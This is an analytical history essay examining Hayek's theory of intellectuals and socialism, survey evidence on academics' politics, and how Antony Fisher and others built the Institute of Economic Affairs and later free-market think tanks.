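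In the Mises Institute's *Hayek on the Intellectuals and Socialism*, the libertarian historian Ralph Raico called this passage astonishing. He wrote that science had advanced through many independent researchers without a central plan, and that the success of many separate engineering projects does not imply that one all-inclusive project would succeed. Both points show that the inference is bad, as Hayek believed too, but people often make bad inferences. Raico suspected that intellectuals made this inference partly out of resentment or a wish for power. He also doubted that scientists and engineers were more socialist than scholars in the humanities.

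Survey evidence supports Raico's doubt. In a 1978 essay, Hayek wrote that engineers and people trained in the physical sciences tend to prefer a deliberately created order. But van de Werfhorst (2019), in *Are universities left‐wing bastions?*, used surveys of about 234,000 people in 31 European countries and found that engineers and accountants were the most right-wing of the professional groups he compared. This finding is stronger evidence against Hayek's 1978 claim than against his 1949 claim, which concerned writers who admired science from outside. The surveys were also carried out between 2002 and 2016, so they cannot show what engineers thought in the 1940s.

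Eugenics illustrates the general pattern better. Farmers could improve animals by selective breeding, Darwin had explained how selection works in nature, and many educated people in the early twentieth century concluded that governments should manage human reproduction. Supporters in Britain included Sidney Webb and Keynes as well as many conservatives, so the mistake Hayek described does not lead only to socialism.

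### Honest error or resentment?

Hayek insisted that intellectuals are honest, yet he wrote that they accept and reject conclusions "without a real understanding of the issues". The two claims are compatible if being honest just means saying what one believes. A columnist can sincerely support a housing policy because it sounds progressive. But a stricter standard of honesty would require him to admit that he doesn't know whether it works, and on Hayek's account he rarely admits this. If Hayek's liberals won over intellectuals because free trade fitted a new picture of the world, these allies would understand free trade no better than they had understood planning and could abandon it as easily.

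Alberto Mingardi, a free-market writer and member of the Mont Pelerin Society, noted in Econlib's *Instead of anti-capitalism we might talk about "economic orthopedics"* (2017) that Hayek treated the politics of intellectuals largely as a problem of strategy. It therefore matters whether intellectuals hold their views through honest error or for some other reason. A better argument may sway someone who is mistaken, but someone who resents his position in society may simply look for another reason to attack it.

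Mises and Schumpeter both emphasised resentment. According to the Harvard philosopher Nozick, in *Why Do Intellectuals Oppose Capitalism?* (1998), Mises thought intellectuals mix socially with successful capitalists and feel humiliated by their own lower status. Nozick replied that sports and dancing instructors also mix with the rich and show no special dislike of capitalism. Schumpeter's theory of disappointed graduates does not easily explain intellectuals who did very well. Raico named Émile Zola, H.G. Wells, Bernard Shaw and John Dewey, none of whom lacked work.

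Raico also cited a remark by the economist Paul Samuelson that Marxist language had been common among Japanese journalists and teachers for decades without any visible effect on Japanese politics. Raico used the remark against Schumpeter, but it is at least as damaging to Hayek, because if Samuelson was right, many Japanese intellectuals adopted Marxism and policy did not follow.

Nozick attributed intellectuals' hostility to capitalism to their schooling. Teachers give praise and high grades to children who are good with words, and these children come to believe that they are the most valuable people and that rewards should go to merit. They later find that the market pays people for supplying what others want, and that former classmates with worse grades have become richer. A classroom also has a central authority that hands out rewards, whereas popularity in the playground depends on other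 children's choices, and bookish children do less well there. Nozick thought this experience made central distribution seem natural to them. He also thought people who work with numbers were less hostile to capitalism than people who work with words, and suggested this was because mathematically gifted children get good marks but less personal approval.

He called this armchair speculation and offered predictions for social scientists to test. For example, intellectuals who started doing well at school late should be less anti-capitalist than those who did well early, and countries with more meritocratic schools should have more left-wing intellectuals. The European figures for engineers and accountants fit his distinction between words and numbers. However, van de Werfhorst also found that professors with degrees in science, engineering or economics were more liberal than other professionals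 with the same kinds of degree, most consistently on immigration. Schooling in words cannot easily explain that difference, so who enters or stays in universities probably matters too.

### Who chooses an intellectual career

Hayek argued that an able person who accepts society as it is can gain influence in many careers, but that intellectual work is the most promising route for one who wants to change it. In his view, conservatives who choose such work despite the pay usually do so because they enjoy it, and they tend to become specialists. Radicals want to influence the public and are more likely to become intellectuals in Hayek's sense.

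Socialists could therefore be a minority of able people but a majority of able intellectuals. Suppose that 20 of every 100 able people are socialists, and that half of them take up intellectual work while only a tenth of the other 80 do. That gives ten socialist intellectuals and eight others, without anyone changing his mind or suffering discrimination. Hayek added in a footnote that prejudice against Jews in other fields helped to explain why so many Jews were intellectuals, which shows that he thought being shut out of other careers could have the same effect as discontent.

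*Why are professors liberal?* (Gross and Fosse, 2012), the best-known study of the question, pooled data from 1974 to 2008 from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, and found 326 professors. Of the professors surveyed from 2000 to 2008, 43% called themselves liberal or extremely liberal, which in the United States means left of centre, and 9% called themselves conservative or extremely conservative.

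Gross and Fosse then used the Blinder-Oaxaca decomposition, which labour economists developed to study gaps in pay (Sen 2010, *why academics are so liberal*). It estimates how much of a difference between two groups comes from differences in their measured characteristics. For instance, if people with graduate degrees generally lean left, some of the professors' leaning reflects their being more likely to have such degrees.

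Four characteristics accounted for 43% of the political gap between professors and other Americans, according to an article about the working paper in Inside Higher Ed, a news site about universities. Professors more often had advanced degrees, incomes that were low for their education, and a high tolerance for controversial ideas. They were also more often Jewish, non-religious, or members of a faith other than theologically conservative Protestantism. The finding on income gives some support to Schumpeter and Nozick, although an association in a survey cannot show that anyone felt resentful.

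To explain the rest, Gross and Fosse suggested that Americans had come to see academic work as suitable for people on the left, much as they see some jobs as men's or women's work. On this theory, a conservative student never seriously considers becoming a professor. Like Hayek's argument, it relies on self-selection, but the students respond to the profession's reputation, whereas Hayek's radicals seek influence. Closing other careers to conservatives would push some into universities if Hayek was right, but might not if they never saw academic work as suitable for them. Gross and Fosse acknowledged that their data could not test the theory directly.

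A follow-up study by Fosse, Gross and Jeremy Freese came closer, using a survey that followed young Americans over time, Inside Higher Ed reported in 2011. Among those aged 24 to 32 with at least a bachelor's degree, 49% of people seeking a doctorate were on the left, compared with 35% of the whole group. Doctoral students were no more likely to have moved left than people who had stopped at a bachelor's degree, and slightly more likely to have moved right. Much of the sorting therefore seems to happen before people become academics, as Hayek's argument requires. The researchers found no link between materialism and avoiding a doctorate, so conservatives' desire for money does not seem to explain the gap. Hayek mentioned the financial sacrifice but put more weight on influence, which the study apparently did not measure.

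Self-selection need not be the whole explanation. Gross, Fosse and Joseph Ma wrote to graduate programme directors, posing as prospective students who had worked for either Barack Obama's or John McCain's presidential campaign, and found no significant bias in the replies. But Peter Wood of the National Association of Scholars, which criticises left-wing bias in universities, objected that bias would more likely appear later, when committees vote on applicants. In a survey of American faculty from 1959 to 1964, much closer to Hayek's time, most of those who had changed party did so after becoming faculty members. This fits Hayek's remark that, once socialism is the accepted view among intellectuals, resisting it takes more courage than joining in. Writing for Heterodox Academy, a group that promotes diversity of opinion in universities, one of the researchers who re-examined that survey argued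 that self-selection and discrimination can easily work together.

These studies measure left-wing identity, which is much broader than socialism. In Europe, van de Werfhorst found professors about 0.2 standard deviations to the left of other professionals in how they placed themselves politically, but only about 0.1 on whether governments should reduce income differences, where they were close to the average for the whole population. Gross and Fosse found no difference between professors and other Americans on economic attitudes, although they suspected that missing answers had hidden one. The modern evidence supports Hayek's argument about careers better than his assumption that the process he describes produces believers in a planned economy.

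Hayek also thought that brilliant socialist teachers were drawing the young towards socialism. Baum, Endara and Paulson (2026), in *Do Faculty Affect Student Partisanship?*, tested a modern version of this claim at a large American public university. They compared students who took the same course when different instructors happened to teach it. Taking about three more courses with Democratic instructors made students 0.4 percentage points less likely to be Democrats, an effect too small to distinguish from zero. They could rule out an increase of more than 0.46 points. The share of students who called themselves liberal still rose from 61% to 69% in college. Classmates seemed to have a small influence, and departments offered more courses on left-wing topics as more left-wing students enrolled. The comparison could not measure the effect of a university where nearly all the teachers lean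 the same way, which was closer to Hayek's concern.

### The liberal's trap and the liberal Utopia

Hayek thought socialism attracted intellectuals because it offered them a whole future society to think about. Liberals had won their main battles in the nineteenth century and then turned to details. For more than fifty years, he wrote, only the socialists had offered an explicit picture of where society should go. People who assumed the truth lay between two extremes therefore kept moving towards socialism, because almost any socialist proposal would look moderate once someone made a more extreme one.

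Hayek thought the liberal thinker had a particular reason for not offering a competing vision of the future. He could influence current policy because people in power shared much of his outlook, and he kept their respect by being practical. If he speculated about how a free society might differ from the existing one, they thought him unsound or even half a socialist. Hayek gave the example of Henry Simons, a Chicago economist whose *Economic Policy for a Free Society* (1948) had drawn that accusation. But if the liberal accepted the support of businessmen, he lost credit with the intellectuals who would have to spread his ideas, so his short-run success limited what he could achieve in the long run.

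Keynes does not fit this argument well. He advised the British government for much of his career and made money in the City of London, yet he still captured the imagination of economists and writers. Perhaps he kept his appeal because he used his access to argue for a change in economic thinking, whereas Hayek had in mind liberals whose allies wanted to keep things as they were. Access to power may therefore weaken a thinker's appeal mainly when his powerful friends will not tolerate calls for change.

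Hayek's remedy was a liberal Utopia, a programme bold enough to interest intellectuals and not limited to what was then politically possible. It should offend powerful interests where necessary, including the trade unions. He thought free trade might still inspire people, but "reasonable freedom of trade" would not. He wanted thinkers to hold to the full principle even if it was unlikely to be carried out in their lifetimes, and to leave compromises to politicians. The IEA's piecemeal early publications did not obviously follow this advice.

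A few pages earlier, Hayek had told liberals to avoid anything resembling extravagance or overstatement. He claimed that a socialist could make the silliest proposals without losing his friends' respect, while a liberal would ruin himself with one impracticable suggestion. This advice is consistent with calling for a liberal Utopia if a proposal can be politically impossible without being unworkable. A proposal to abolish all tariffs may have no chance in parliament, but an economist can still explain carefully what would happen if it passed. A liberal Utopia would then be ambitious in its aims and cautious in its reasoning. But intellectuals, as Hayek described them, know too little about particular issues to tell whether a politically impossible plan is also unworkable. They might reject a well-argued plan as impracticable because it was unfamiliar.

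Hayek also told liberals not to insist on complete agreement, because orthodoxy of any kind "of necessity antagonizes all intellectuals". This is plainly false, since strict doctrines have attracted many intellectuals. Raico pointed to the thousands of western intellectuals who defended Soviet Communism, and to Martin Heidegger and Ezra Pound on the fascist side. The advice is better than the claim, because a movement that wants original minds has to let them disagree.

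### Causes other than socialism

Hayek's argument about careers applies to discontent with any system. In a socialist country, people who wanted markets would be the ones with reason to write and teach. He reported that German students who had never known a free society were more enthusiastic about liberalism than students in the Western democracies. Nozick noticed that his theory seemed to predict resentful intellectuals under every system, so he limited it to societies that appear to promise rewards for merit.

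In a dictatorship, the state controls publishing and university posts, so discontented people cannot easily gain influence through an intellectual career, while those who conform may do well. Raico quoted the historian Golo Mann's diary from May 1933, which describes Goebbels telling a meeting of writers that intellectuals would come to the Nazis once the Nazis had power. The writers applauded. Hayek's argument therefore seems to depend on a fairly free press and independent universities.

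Opponents of the free market have since borrowed the strategy. Mingardi wrote in Econlib that the Hewlett Foundation, an American charity, gave about $60 million to replace neoliberalism with new economic ideas. The historian Quinn Slobodian had traced the plan to Hayek's aim of persuading second-hand dealers in ideas. Several contributors to a 2019 journal issue that Hewlett supported held posts in the Biden administration within two years. This is poor evidence for Hayek's theory, because they took their ideas into government themselves, without having to wait for teachers and journalists to win over the public. Mingardi contrasted this with the free-market revival, which took more than thirty years to find friendly politicians and whose leading theorists mostly stayed out of government.

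### Did Hayek come to doubt his strategy?

Mingardi also suggested that Hayek became more critical of his own strategy. He thought that in *Law, Legislation and Liberty* (1973–79) and *The Fatal Conceit* (1988), Hayek gave more weight to instincts and mental biases that make it hard for anyone, intellectuals included, to accept an order that nobody designed. Mingardi doubted that the strategy had succeeded on its own terms, since he thought most journalists and schoolteachers were still socialists at the height of Thatcher's and Reagan's influence.

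In 1949, Hayek attributed intellectuals' socialism to mistaken theories and the lack of an attractive alternative. He later argued, in the epilogue to *Law, Legislation and Liberty*, that human beings evolved in small bands that shared their food and pursued common aims, and that socialism appeals to feelings left over from that life. This makes persuasion look harder, because a better theory cannot remove an instinct. But Hayek thought that people could learn rules that restrain their instincts, so persuasion still had a purpose.

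Hayek appears to have kept to the strategy in the books. In the first volume of *Law, Legislation and Liberty* he again defended Utopian thinking, arguing that rational policy needs an ideal picture of society even if nobody can fully achieve it. He also repeated that his opponents were honestly mistaken, as Raico noted with some impatience. The third volume includes a model constitution, unlikely to be adopted soon, in which citizens would vote for one of the two legislative chambers only once in their lives, at the age of 45.

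*The Fatal Conceit* is less reliable evidence, because scholars dispute how much of the final text is the work of its editor, W.W. Bartley. The book grew out of Hayek's 1978 plan for a public debate, probably in Paris, between leading socialist theorists and defenders of the market on whether socialism had been a mistake.

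## Antony Fisher and the design of the Institute of Economic Affairs

Antony Fisher (1915–1988) studied engineering at Cambridge, flew fighters in the Battle of Britain and became a farmer before he founded the Institute of Economic Affairs. He read *The Road to Serfdom* in the *Reader's Digest* condensation and went to the LSE to ask Hayek what he could do about the growth of the state. By Fisher's account, Hayek told him not to waste his time on the political career he was considering, but to supply intellectuals with better ideas, because they decided which policies politicians would later adopt.

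The IEA has told this story about its founding for decades. Niemietz, in *The IEA begins. The origin story of the "Tufton Street" cabal*, counts the 1949 essay as one of the institute's two indirect founding documents, though he adds that it is not a manual for running a think tank. If the story is accurate, the IEA was close to a deliberate test of Hayek's theory. But the evidence is mostly two men's differing recollections from decades later.

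### What Fisher and Hayek remembered

The fullest version comes from Fisher's book *Must History Repeat Itself?* (1974), in which Hayek advises him to join others in forming "a scholarly research organisation" that would provide universities, schools, journalists and broadcasters with studies of how markets work. Later writers mostly copy this version. Frost (2008) quotes the passage in the biography *Antony Fisher*, and Blundell (2015) quotes it in *Waging the War of Ideas*, taking it from *Thinking the Unthinkable*, Richard Cockett's history of the free-market think tanks.

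By 1974 the IEA had been doing exactly that for well over ten years, which may have shaped how Fisher remembered the advice. In his account, Hayek also used the phrase "second-hand dealers in ideas", which Hayek did not publish until 1949. Hayek may have used it in conversation first, or Fisher may have taken it from the essay.

In the better-known version, Fisher asks whether he should enter politics, and Hayek says no, he must first reach the teachers and writers, and the politicians will follow. This version goes back at least to *How To Move a Nation*, Blundell's 1987 article in Reason. Blundell, who knew Fisher well, said Fisher always repeated the exchange almost word for word. Blundell's own wording varied more. In his 1999 version, Fisher announces that he is going into politics to put everything right, and Hayek retorts that he is not.

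Neither version of the dialogue includes advice to set up an organisation. Fisher did not mention such advice either when he spoke at the IEA's thirtieth-birthday party in July 1985. He credited Hayek with two rules, to keep out of politics and to make an intellectual case. The idea of an institute may therefore have been Fisher's.

According to Blundell, Hayek used to say that he could not remember the meeting, although he never disowned the advice. Yet DeSmog's *The 'Second Hand Dealers in Ideas' Who Sold Us Neoliberalism* (2014), published by a website that campaigns on climate change, quotes him recalling it with some pride. He said he had "considerable trouble" persuading Fisher that mass propaganda was futile, but convinced him that the institute was needed. He added that the IEA had become a model for others across the western half of the globe. He can hardly have said this before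 the mid-1970s, when people abroad began to copy the IEA, so his recollection is at least as late as Fisher's.

Both accounts of what Hayek remembered could be right. DeSmog reports that Fisher spoke to the Mont Pelerin Society in Venice in September 1954. The society invited him to join that year, so the two men had other chances to talk, and "considerable trouble" sounds like more than one conversation. Hayek could have forgotten Fisher's visit in the 1940s, when they were strangers, and remembered their later arguments.

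### 1945, 1947 or 1948?

In his 1985 speech Fisher placed his meeting with Hayek forty years earlier "almost to the day", which means early July 1945. Frost also gives 1945. Blundell started the story in 1946 in his *Reason* article but settled on 1945 after some research. Fisher's RAF record showed that he was moving that summer to a ministry ten minutes' walk from the LSE, and the school was returning from its wartime quarters in Cambridge at about the same time. This shows that the two men could easily have met in 1945, but doesn't prove that they did.

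Moore (2025), in *Waging the War of Ideas*, a post for the Economic History Society that shares its title with Blundell's book, dates the visit to 1947 and cites Cockett. Davies (2019), in *Think-tanks, policy formation, and the 'revival' of classical liberal economics*, gives 1948 without a source. A later date would make it easier to explain why Hayek used a phrase from the 1949 essay. But Frost says Fisher began his pamphlet *The Case for Freedom* shortly after the meeting, and it came out in 1948, which leaves little time if they met that year. On balance, 1945 seems the most likely date, though it depends on Fisher's memory.

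A letter of 22 May 1956 is better evidence of what Fisher believed while setting up the IEA. He wrote to his collaborator Oliver Smedley that people engaged in intellectual work must have a considerable effect on the average person through newspapers, radio and television. He added that socialism had spread this way and that it was time to reverse the process. This is Hayek's argument in brief, written seven months before the institute opened. Fisher could have learned it from a conversation, the essay, or both.

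Fisher already supported free markets when he met Hayek. Davies, a historian on the IEA's staff, found that Fisher was active in the Individualist movement of Sir Ernest Benn, who had been campaigning against large government since the 1920s. Benn had opened an Individualist Bookshop in 1927 and formed the Society of Individualists in 1942, initially to oppose the Beveridge Report. Smedley, a former paratrooper who denounced farm subsidies, was a prominent member. Fisher thus already had the cause and some of the allies, but he could still learn from Hayek whom to persuade.

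### From chickens to a trust deed

Fisher did not act on the advice for years. He bought a farm in Sussex, wrote to newspapers about state planning, and fought a law that let the government take land from inefficient farmers. In 1949 he heard Ralph Harris, a young Conservative Party lecturer, argue in East Grinstead that prices allocated scarce goods better than rationing did. Fisher walked him to the station and said that one day he would like to set up an organisation to do for the non-Labour parties what the Fabian Society had done for Labour. Harris replied that he would like to run it. The Fabians, who included Sidney Webb, were socialists who published research and argued for gradual reform.

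In August 1952 foot-and-mouth disease reached Fisher's farm, and government vets slaughtered his herd. He spent the compensation on a trip to the United States, where he visited the Foundation for Economic Education (FEE), which Leonard Read had set up near New York to explain free markets to ordinary readers. Cockett, whom DeSmog quotes, wrote that Fisher came home with the model for his think tank. Blundell wrote that Fisher was looking for an institute to copy and failed to find one. Both accounts may be partly right, since Fisher admired FEE's popular style but the IEA ended up with a different one.

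The trip certainly gave him a way to pay for an institute. F.A. Harper, an economist at FEE, told him about the factory farming of chickens, and at Cornell University he saw 15,000 birds in a single building. British law banned egg imports, so Fisher wrapped 24 fertilised eggs in silver paper, passed them off as Easter eggs and carried them home in his hand luggage. In 1953 he and a neighbour started the Buxted Chicken Company with £1,000 in cash and a bank loan of £5,000. The company was making a profit by September 1954.

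The IEA's first book, *The Free Convertibility of Sterling* by Fisher's friend George Winder, appeared in June 1955, before the institute legally existed. A favourable review by Henry Hazlitt in *Newsweek* quickly sold all 2,000 copies. That November Fisher, Smedley and J.S. Harding signed the trust deed. Smedley had suggested the institute's name, and he rented it a room in his own offices, with one table and one chair, for £3 a week.

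Fisher had not spoken to Harris since 1949, but in the summer of 1956 he gave him lunch and offered him the job. Harris was then writing editorials for the *Glasgow Herald*. He opened the office on 1 January 1957, and Arthur Seldon, an economist with the brewers' trade association, soon joined him. Seldon had grown up a socialist in London's East End but changed his mind at the LSE, where Hayek was one of his teachers. As a sensible precaution, he kept his job with the brewers until 1961.

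Fisher gave only £250 at the start. Harris joined on the promise of a £1,000 budget and a part-time salary of £10 a week, which Blundell says was also the starting salary of Buxted's general manager. Fisher was soon giving £12,000 a year from his own fortune, according to DeSmog.

The institute later received money from business. After Harris and Seldon wrote a book on advertising and the left-wing economist Nicholas Kaldor criticised it, companies began asking how they could help, and Seldon told them to send a cheque. The share of early income that came from business is not clear from this anecdote or from the founders' assurances about their independence. Moore names Cockett and Ben Jackson as the historians who have studied the institute's funding in its archive, which is now in San Francisco. Blundell reported that by 1987, 250 large companies supported the IEA and its budget was approaching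 a million dollars.

Hayek had warned that a liberal who took businessmen's support would lose credit with the intellectuals. In the advertising episode, an intellectual's attack attracted the businessmen. The founders tried to protect themselves by refusing government money and accepting only gifts without conditions. Seldon warned donors that the IEA would not necessarily write what they wanted to hear. Donors can still influence an institute that takes no orders, because it may choose subjects they like. A defence of advertising was welcome to companies that advertised.

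### Three thousand copies

For some months Harris and Fisher could not agree on what the institute should publish. Fisher loved short popular pieces like those in *Reader's Digest*, and he posted heavily marked FEE pamphlets to Harris. Harris liked much of their content but thought they were not scholarly enough for Britain. In the summer of 1957 Seldon submitted *Pensions in a Free Society*, which settled the matter. *Arthur Seldon and the Institute of Economic Affairs*, by Blundell, Davies and colleagues, describes the resulting format: plain English, full footnotes, a reading list and questions for class discussion, with any mathematics boxed off from the main argument.

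Fisher complained that it was all rather dull and asked why he couldn't have "more fun for my money". But he ran the IEA as he ran his companies, by picking people and leaving them alone. Hayek had supposedly talked him out of mass propaganda, yet Fisher still wanted something like it in 1957. The institute took the course that Hayek, by then in Chicago, would have recommended, because Harris and Seldon preferred it.

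Seldon shared Hayek's theory. He compared the IEA to artillery that would fire ideas at the intellectuals from a distance and leave the hand-to-hand fighting to others. His style also owed something to Edwin Cannan, the LSE's first head of economics, who had insisted on clear writing and whose former students passed the habit on to Seldon. Davies concludes that this LSE tradition, much more than Hayek, was the main intellectual influence on the early IEA.

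A typical paper ran to about 10,000 words, with a first printing of 3,000 copies. Such a small print run, tiny beside the circulation of the condensed *Road to Serfdom*, makes sense only if a few thousand readers can pass an argument on to everyone else. Harris and Seldon aimed at journalists on the serious newspapers, who might review a paper or base a column on it, and they sold copies to universities and schools. At a party in Hampstead, Blundell met a man who said he owed his whole career to the IEA. As an Oxford student, the man was always behind with his work, and whenever he had an essay to write he looked for the IEA paper on the subject.

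That student fits Keynes's account of influence at least as well as Hayek's, since he absorbed his economics early and directly, not through a journalist. The IEA also aimed at a narrower group than Hayek's definition covers. An economic study of pensions was more useful to a leader writer than to a novelist, and the founders spoke of reaching teachers, academics, journalists and broadcasters. They seem to have given little thought to the clergymen, novelists and cartoonists on Hayek's list.

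Academics were slow to write for the IEA because it paid little and the work could damage a young economist's career. Jack Wiseman, an economist who did write for it, remembered a colleague at the LSE asking whether he was one of "that fascist lot". Harris and Seldon therefore wrote most of the first titles themselves. The situation improved in 1960 with the Hobart Papers, a series named after the institute's new address. Norman Macrae of *The Economist* reviewed the first one politely but remarked in private that only a fool would write the second, which he then wrote himself.

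### The paper that troubled Edward Heath

The first Hobart Paper was a study by Basil Yamey, an LSE-trained economist, of resale price maintenance, in which manufacturers set the prices shops had to charge. Fisher found it dry and feared nobody would read it. But Yamey estimated that the practice cost shoppers £180 million a year, newspapers took up the figure, and the paper went through four editions in five years. Edward Heath, the minister responsible for trade, pushed abolition through Parliament in 1964 against strong opposition from small shopkeepers and many in his own party. Over lunch at the IEA, Heath pointed at Yamey and called him the cause of all his trouble.

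Blundell treats this as one of the rare cases in which an IEA paper affected policy directly. The paper took four years to have this effect, and did so without first changing the climate of opinion. A specific proposal with a striking number reached a minister who was willing to use it, much as a short briefing reached the Brazilian mayors. Heath's remark shouldn't be given too much weight, though, because it was a joke made to his hosts, who passed it on. In 1956 Parliament had also banned manufacturers from collectively enforcing fixed prices, so the practice was already under attack when Yamey wrote.

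### Keeping out of politics

The IEA did not lobby or attach itself to a party. This is the choice that looks most like obedience to Hayek, but Blundell also attributes it to the founders' own distaste for politics and to charity law. As a charity, the IEA had tax advantages but could not campaign politically, so the law would have kept it away from the parties even if Fisher had never met Hayek.

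The founders' backgrounds were also a practical reason to keep the institute independent of political parties. Harris came from the market-friendly wing of the Conservative Party, while Seldon, Smedley and the first chairman of the trustees, Lord Grantchester, were old-fashioned Liberals. An institute tied to either party would have lost some of the people building it. Seldon later calculated that about a fifth of his authors leaned broadly left.

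Charitable status also gave the founders a reason to hide their aim of teaching free-market economics. In a letter that DeSmog prints, Smedley told Fisher it was "imperative that we should give no indication in our literature" of educating the public in a direction that people might see as politically biased. He explained that if they said openly that they were re-teaching the economics of the free market, their enemies might question whether their motives were charitable. He had therefore written a draft of the institute's literature "in rather cagey terms".

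The letter is damaging because it sets out a founder's plan to mislead people about a charity's purpose. It is less clear how far the IEA carried out the plan. In its first brochure, the IEA claimed to care only for "economic truth", whatever the current "political considerations". But the same brochure gave its ultimate aim as a society that understood free-market economics and the moral basis of private property, so anyone who read that far could tell that the institute favoured free markets.

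Hayek wanted liberals to proclaim their ideal and win over honest opponents by argument. Nothing in his theory called for concealment, and a journalist who discovered that a charity had disguised its aims would have had good reason to distrust its research. Smedley's advice on this point conflicts with Hayek's because Smedley was thinking about a legal risk rather than persuasion.

### Reforms without a philosophy

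The IEA's papers of the 1960s dealt with separate problems such as rent control, public libraries, blood donation, local taxes and the market in land, and in each case the writers looked for ways to give people more choice or make suppliers compete. Davies found no general defence of capitalism or general attack on socialism in the institute's early publications. British free-market groups since the 1870s had begun with a popular case for individualism and then drawn conclusions from it about the issues of the day. Davies thinks the nearest model for the IEA's method was the early Fabians.

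The IEA departed from Hayek's essay on a point he thought essential. He had asked for a liberal Utopia, but the IEA published studies of particular subjects, such as public libraries. Readers had to infer the philosophy from the publications as a whole.

The gap is narrower than it looks, because someone who read a dozen of these papers would have met the same general principle in each, and Hayek expected such principles to appeal to intellectuals. In his prefaces, Seldon also argued that as people grew richer, they could pay for more of what they wanted and would need less from the state, so each reform was a small part of a change already under way. Davies points out that the Fabians had made the same kind of argument, but with history moving towards a larger role for the state.

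The IEA followed Hayek closely on political feasibility. Seldon told his authors to follow their analysis wherever it led and ignore what politicians thought possible, and he commissioned the economist W.H. Hutt's paper *Politically Impossible?* to defend this rule. As a result, some early papers on welfare and education were radical, even though the programme as a whole looked moderate. According to Frost, politicians often put down an IEA paper convinced that Harris and Seldon were hopelessly naive.

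Several causes now associated with the IEA were missing from its early lists. One early paper called for private telephone services, but there was no sustained case for selling state industries, and little on free trade. The main opponent was Keynes, and Marx hardly figured. Davies concludes that Harris, Seldon and their authors worked out a general philosophy as they went along, and that writers who credit them with a complete plan in 1955 are reading later developments into the IEA's early years. Davies is an IEA employee answering critics who see a designed neoliberal project, so he has some interest in minimising how much was planned. But the titles are public, and they are hard to reconcile with a complete plan.

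## How donors and later think tanks applied or rejected the theory

Hayek's essay implied that donors should pay thinkers to work out the principles of a free society, help people who shared those principles become teachers and writers, keep both groups away from political parties and business lobbies, and wait for results. The essay did not say how to divide the money between original thinkers and the people who pass their ideas on, and free-market donors divided it in very different ways.

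### The Volker Fund

William Volker made a fortune selling home furnishings in Kansas City and put half of it into a charitable fund in 1932. McVicar, in *Aggressive Philanthropy*, describes a devout man who called himself a Christian Socialist and gave anonymously to people in need. When Volker died in November 1947, the fund received about $15 million more. His nephew Harold Luhnow, who already ran the fund, redirected its giving towards scholars who opposed government interference in the economy.

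Luhnow, who admired *The Road to Serfdom*, met Hayek in 1945. *Mont Pèlerin 1947* (Caldwell 2020) reports that Hayek asked him that August for $500,000 to found an international society of scholars, and that Luhnow refused within a month. In October 1946 Hayek asked only for the travel costs of Americans attending a first meeting in Switzerland, and Luhnow agreed about a week later.

In January 1947 Luhnow reported "a violent reaction" among the fund's directors to some of the names on the guest list, and proposed a committee to vet the Americans. Hayek had already sent the invitations. He cabled the names of eleven people whose fares he needed the fund to pay, and warned that the Swiss money might disappear if he postponed the meeting. Luhnow agreed to pay for all eleven but asked Hayek to invite several people Luhnow had chosen, including Leonard Read. Philanthropy Roundtable's *William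 Volker Fund* reports that 17 Americans flew over on the fund's money, which is plausible if the fund also paid for most of Luhnow's nominees. Hayek kept his own list mainly because the deadline left Luhnow no time to enforce his wishes.

Hayek told Luhnow that he expected no immediate results. He explained that the organisers would invite people who were "in the first place scholars and writers", to avoid any impression that business interests were behind the conference. Jasper Crane, an executive at the chemical company DuPont, could come only as an observer. Hayek was partly concerned with appearances, since the fares came from a furnishings fortune and a spokesman for the Swiss watch industry had raised the rest of the money.

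The fund later supported scholars who could not get posts in American universities, including Mises, and helped bring Hayek to Chicago. Blundell traces Friedman's *Capitalism and Freedom* and Hayek's *The Constitution of Liberty* to meetings the fund paid for. The fund also sent free-market books to almost every college library in North America. Most of this money went to original thinkers, which was a sensible first step if liberals lacked an up-to-date philosophy for intellectuals to spread.

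Donors found it hard to predict what their funding would produce. Luhnow wanted an American version of *The Road to Serfdom*, so he backed a study of free markets led by the economist Aaron Director at the University of Chicago. The project failed in its original aim because Director never delivered the book, but Caldwell thinks it helped to create the Chicago school of economics.

### Recruiting future intellectuals

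F.A. Harper, who told Fisher about factory farming, had taught *The Road to Serfdom* at Cornell until a trustee asked him to stop. He later joined the Volker Fund's staff, and in 1961, as the fund was winding down, he founded the Institute for Humane Studies (IHS). IHS took over the fund's method of finding promising young people, getting to know them and supporting their careers. By the late 1980s it did little else. Blundell, then its president, said it looked for people who favoured markets and were set on scholarly or intellectual careers. It also had a new programme to find future journalists, novelists, film-makers and clergymen, which came closer to Hayek's list of occupations than anything the IEA had tried.

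IHS tried to correct the imbalance that Hayek thought self-selection produced. If only eight of 80 able people who accept the market take up intellectual work, a programme that recruits three more raises their number by over a third. But IHS chose people who already intended to follow intellectual careers, and many would presumably have done so without its help. Joseph Bast (2005) asked in *A Guide to Classical-Liberal Think Tanks* whether future leading scholars need or benefit from this kind of help. His question is a good one, although he ran the Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank in Chicago, and so competed with IHS for donors.

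Blundell estimated in 1989 that donors had wasted several hundred million dollars, and possibly a billion, on endowing university chairs of free enterprise. He thought free-market ideas were winning in economics anyway and wanted donors to turn to history, moral philosophy and literature. He was also sure, though he gave no evidence, that the debate on the environment would have been different if a small research centre in Montana had been able to train a hundred PhDs. Baum and colleagues found that instructors barely affect their students' party loyalties, so such graduates would probably have had to influence the debate mainly through their writing.

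### Fisher's institutes

Fisher spent his later years helping others copy the IEA. A group led by the businessman Patrick Boyle founded the Fraser Institute in Vancouver in 1974, and Fisher became its acting director the following year. In 1978 he and William Casey, who later ran the CIA under Reagan, founded what became the Manhattan Institute in New York. Fisher wrote in 1979 that he hoped to establish another 25 institutes, which would together publish 250 to 350 new books a year in some 17 languages. In 1981 he and his wife Dorian set up the Atlas Economic Research Foundation in San Francisco to help such institutes get started.

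The sums were small. Chafuen says in *atlas economic research foundation atlas network early history* that a $30,000 gift from the Scaife Foundation was a fifth of Atlas's early budget, so the whole budget was about $150,000. The largest of Atlas's first grants was $36,000, for conferences that the Fraser Institute organised. Fisher put the combined budgets of the 15 think tanks in Atlas's 1983 report at $5 million. By 1985 he counted 27 institutes in 17 countries with a total income of $7 million, an average of about $260,000 each.

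Several of these ventures failed, including institutes in Paris, Italy and Chicago and one in Dallas named after Fisher. Alex Chafuen, who joined Atlas in 1985, blamed the short life of another institute on a lack of management talent and "the preponderant role of intellectuals". Blaming intellectuals was awkward for a movement that began from Hayek's essay, although Hayek never claimed that they could manage organizations.

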